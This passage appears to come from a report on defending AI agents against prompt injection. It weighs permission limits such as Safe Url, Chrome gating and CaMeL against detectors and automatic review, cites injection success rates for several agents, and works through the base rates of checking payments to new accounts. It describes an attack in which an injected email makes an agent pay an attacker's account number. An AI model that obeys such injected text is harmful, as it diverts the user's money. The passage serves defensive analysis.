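The main objection to relying on limits is that they permit any harmful action that falls within them. In the electricity bill example, the agent leaks nothing through a web address, so Safe Url would not stop the attack. Chrome's gating function would have to allow access to both the mailbox and the bank, since the task needs them. CaMeL's program would already include a payment that takes its amount and account number from an email, so the attacker could supply the account number without changing any of the program's steps. A CaMeL policy could reject account numbers from emails, but it would also reject the supplier's real one.

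Tighter limits help only if someone can say in advance which actions are harmful. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained about agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task. Chrome's confirmation step requires the user to judge whether a particular payment is right. A person or a detector therefore still has to make some judgement of intent.

Detectors can still add protection, though the benefit depends on the agent. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on several agents. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex. For recent Claude models, the rate was 0.09% without extra safeguards and zero with auto mode. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so auto mode might make a larger difference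 against attacks developed for the newer ones.

Limits can also make detection more useful by reducing the number of actions that need a check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which studies fraud in calls, recommends checking mainly high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay saved accounts without a check and checks only payments to new accounts, 1 in 50 of which is fraudulent. At the same 83% detection rate and 2.5% false positive rate, 40% of alarms would be correct instead of 3%.

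The detector might do worse than that in practice, because genuine changes of account look much like fraudulent ones. But if the rates held, the break-even cost of a false alarm on the 84-euro payment would rise from 2.80 euros to about 57 euros. It would then be worth holding the payment while someone phoned the supplier on the number from an old bill.
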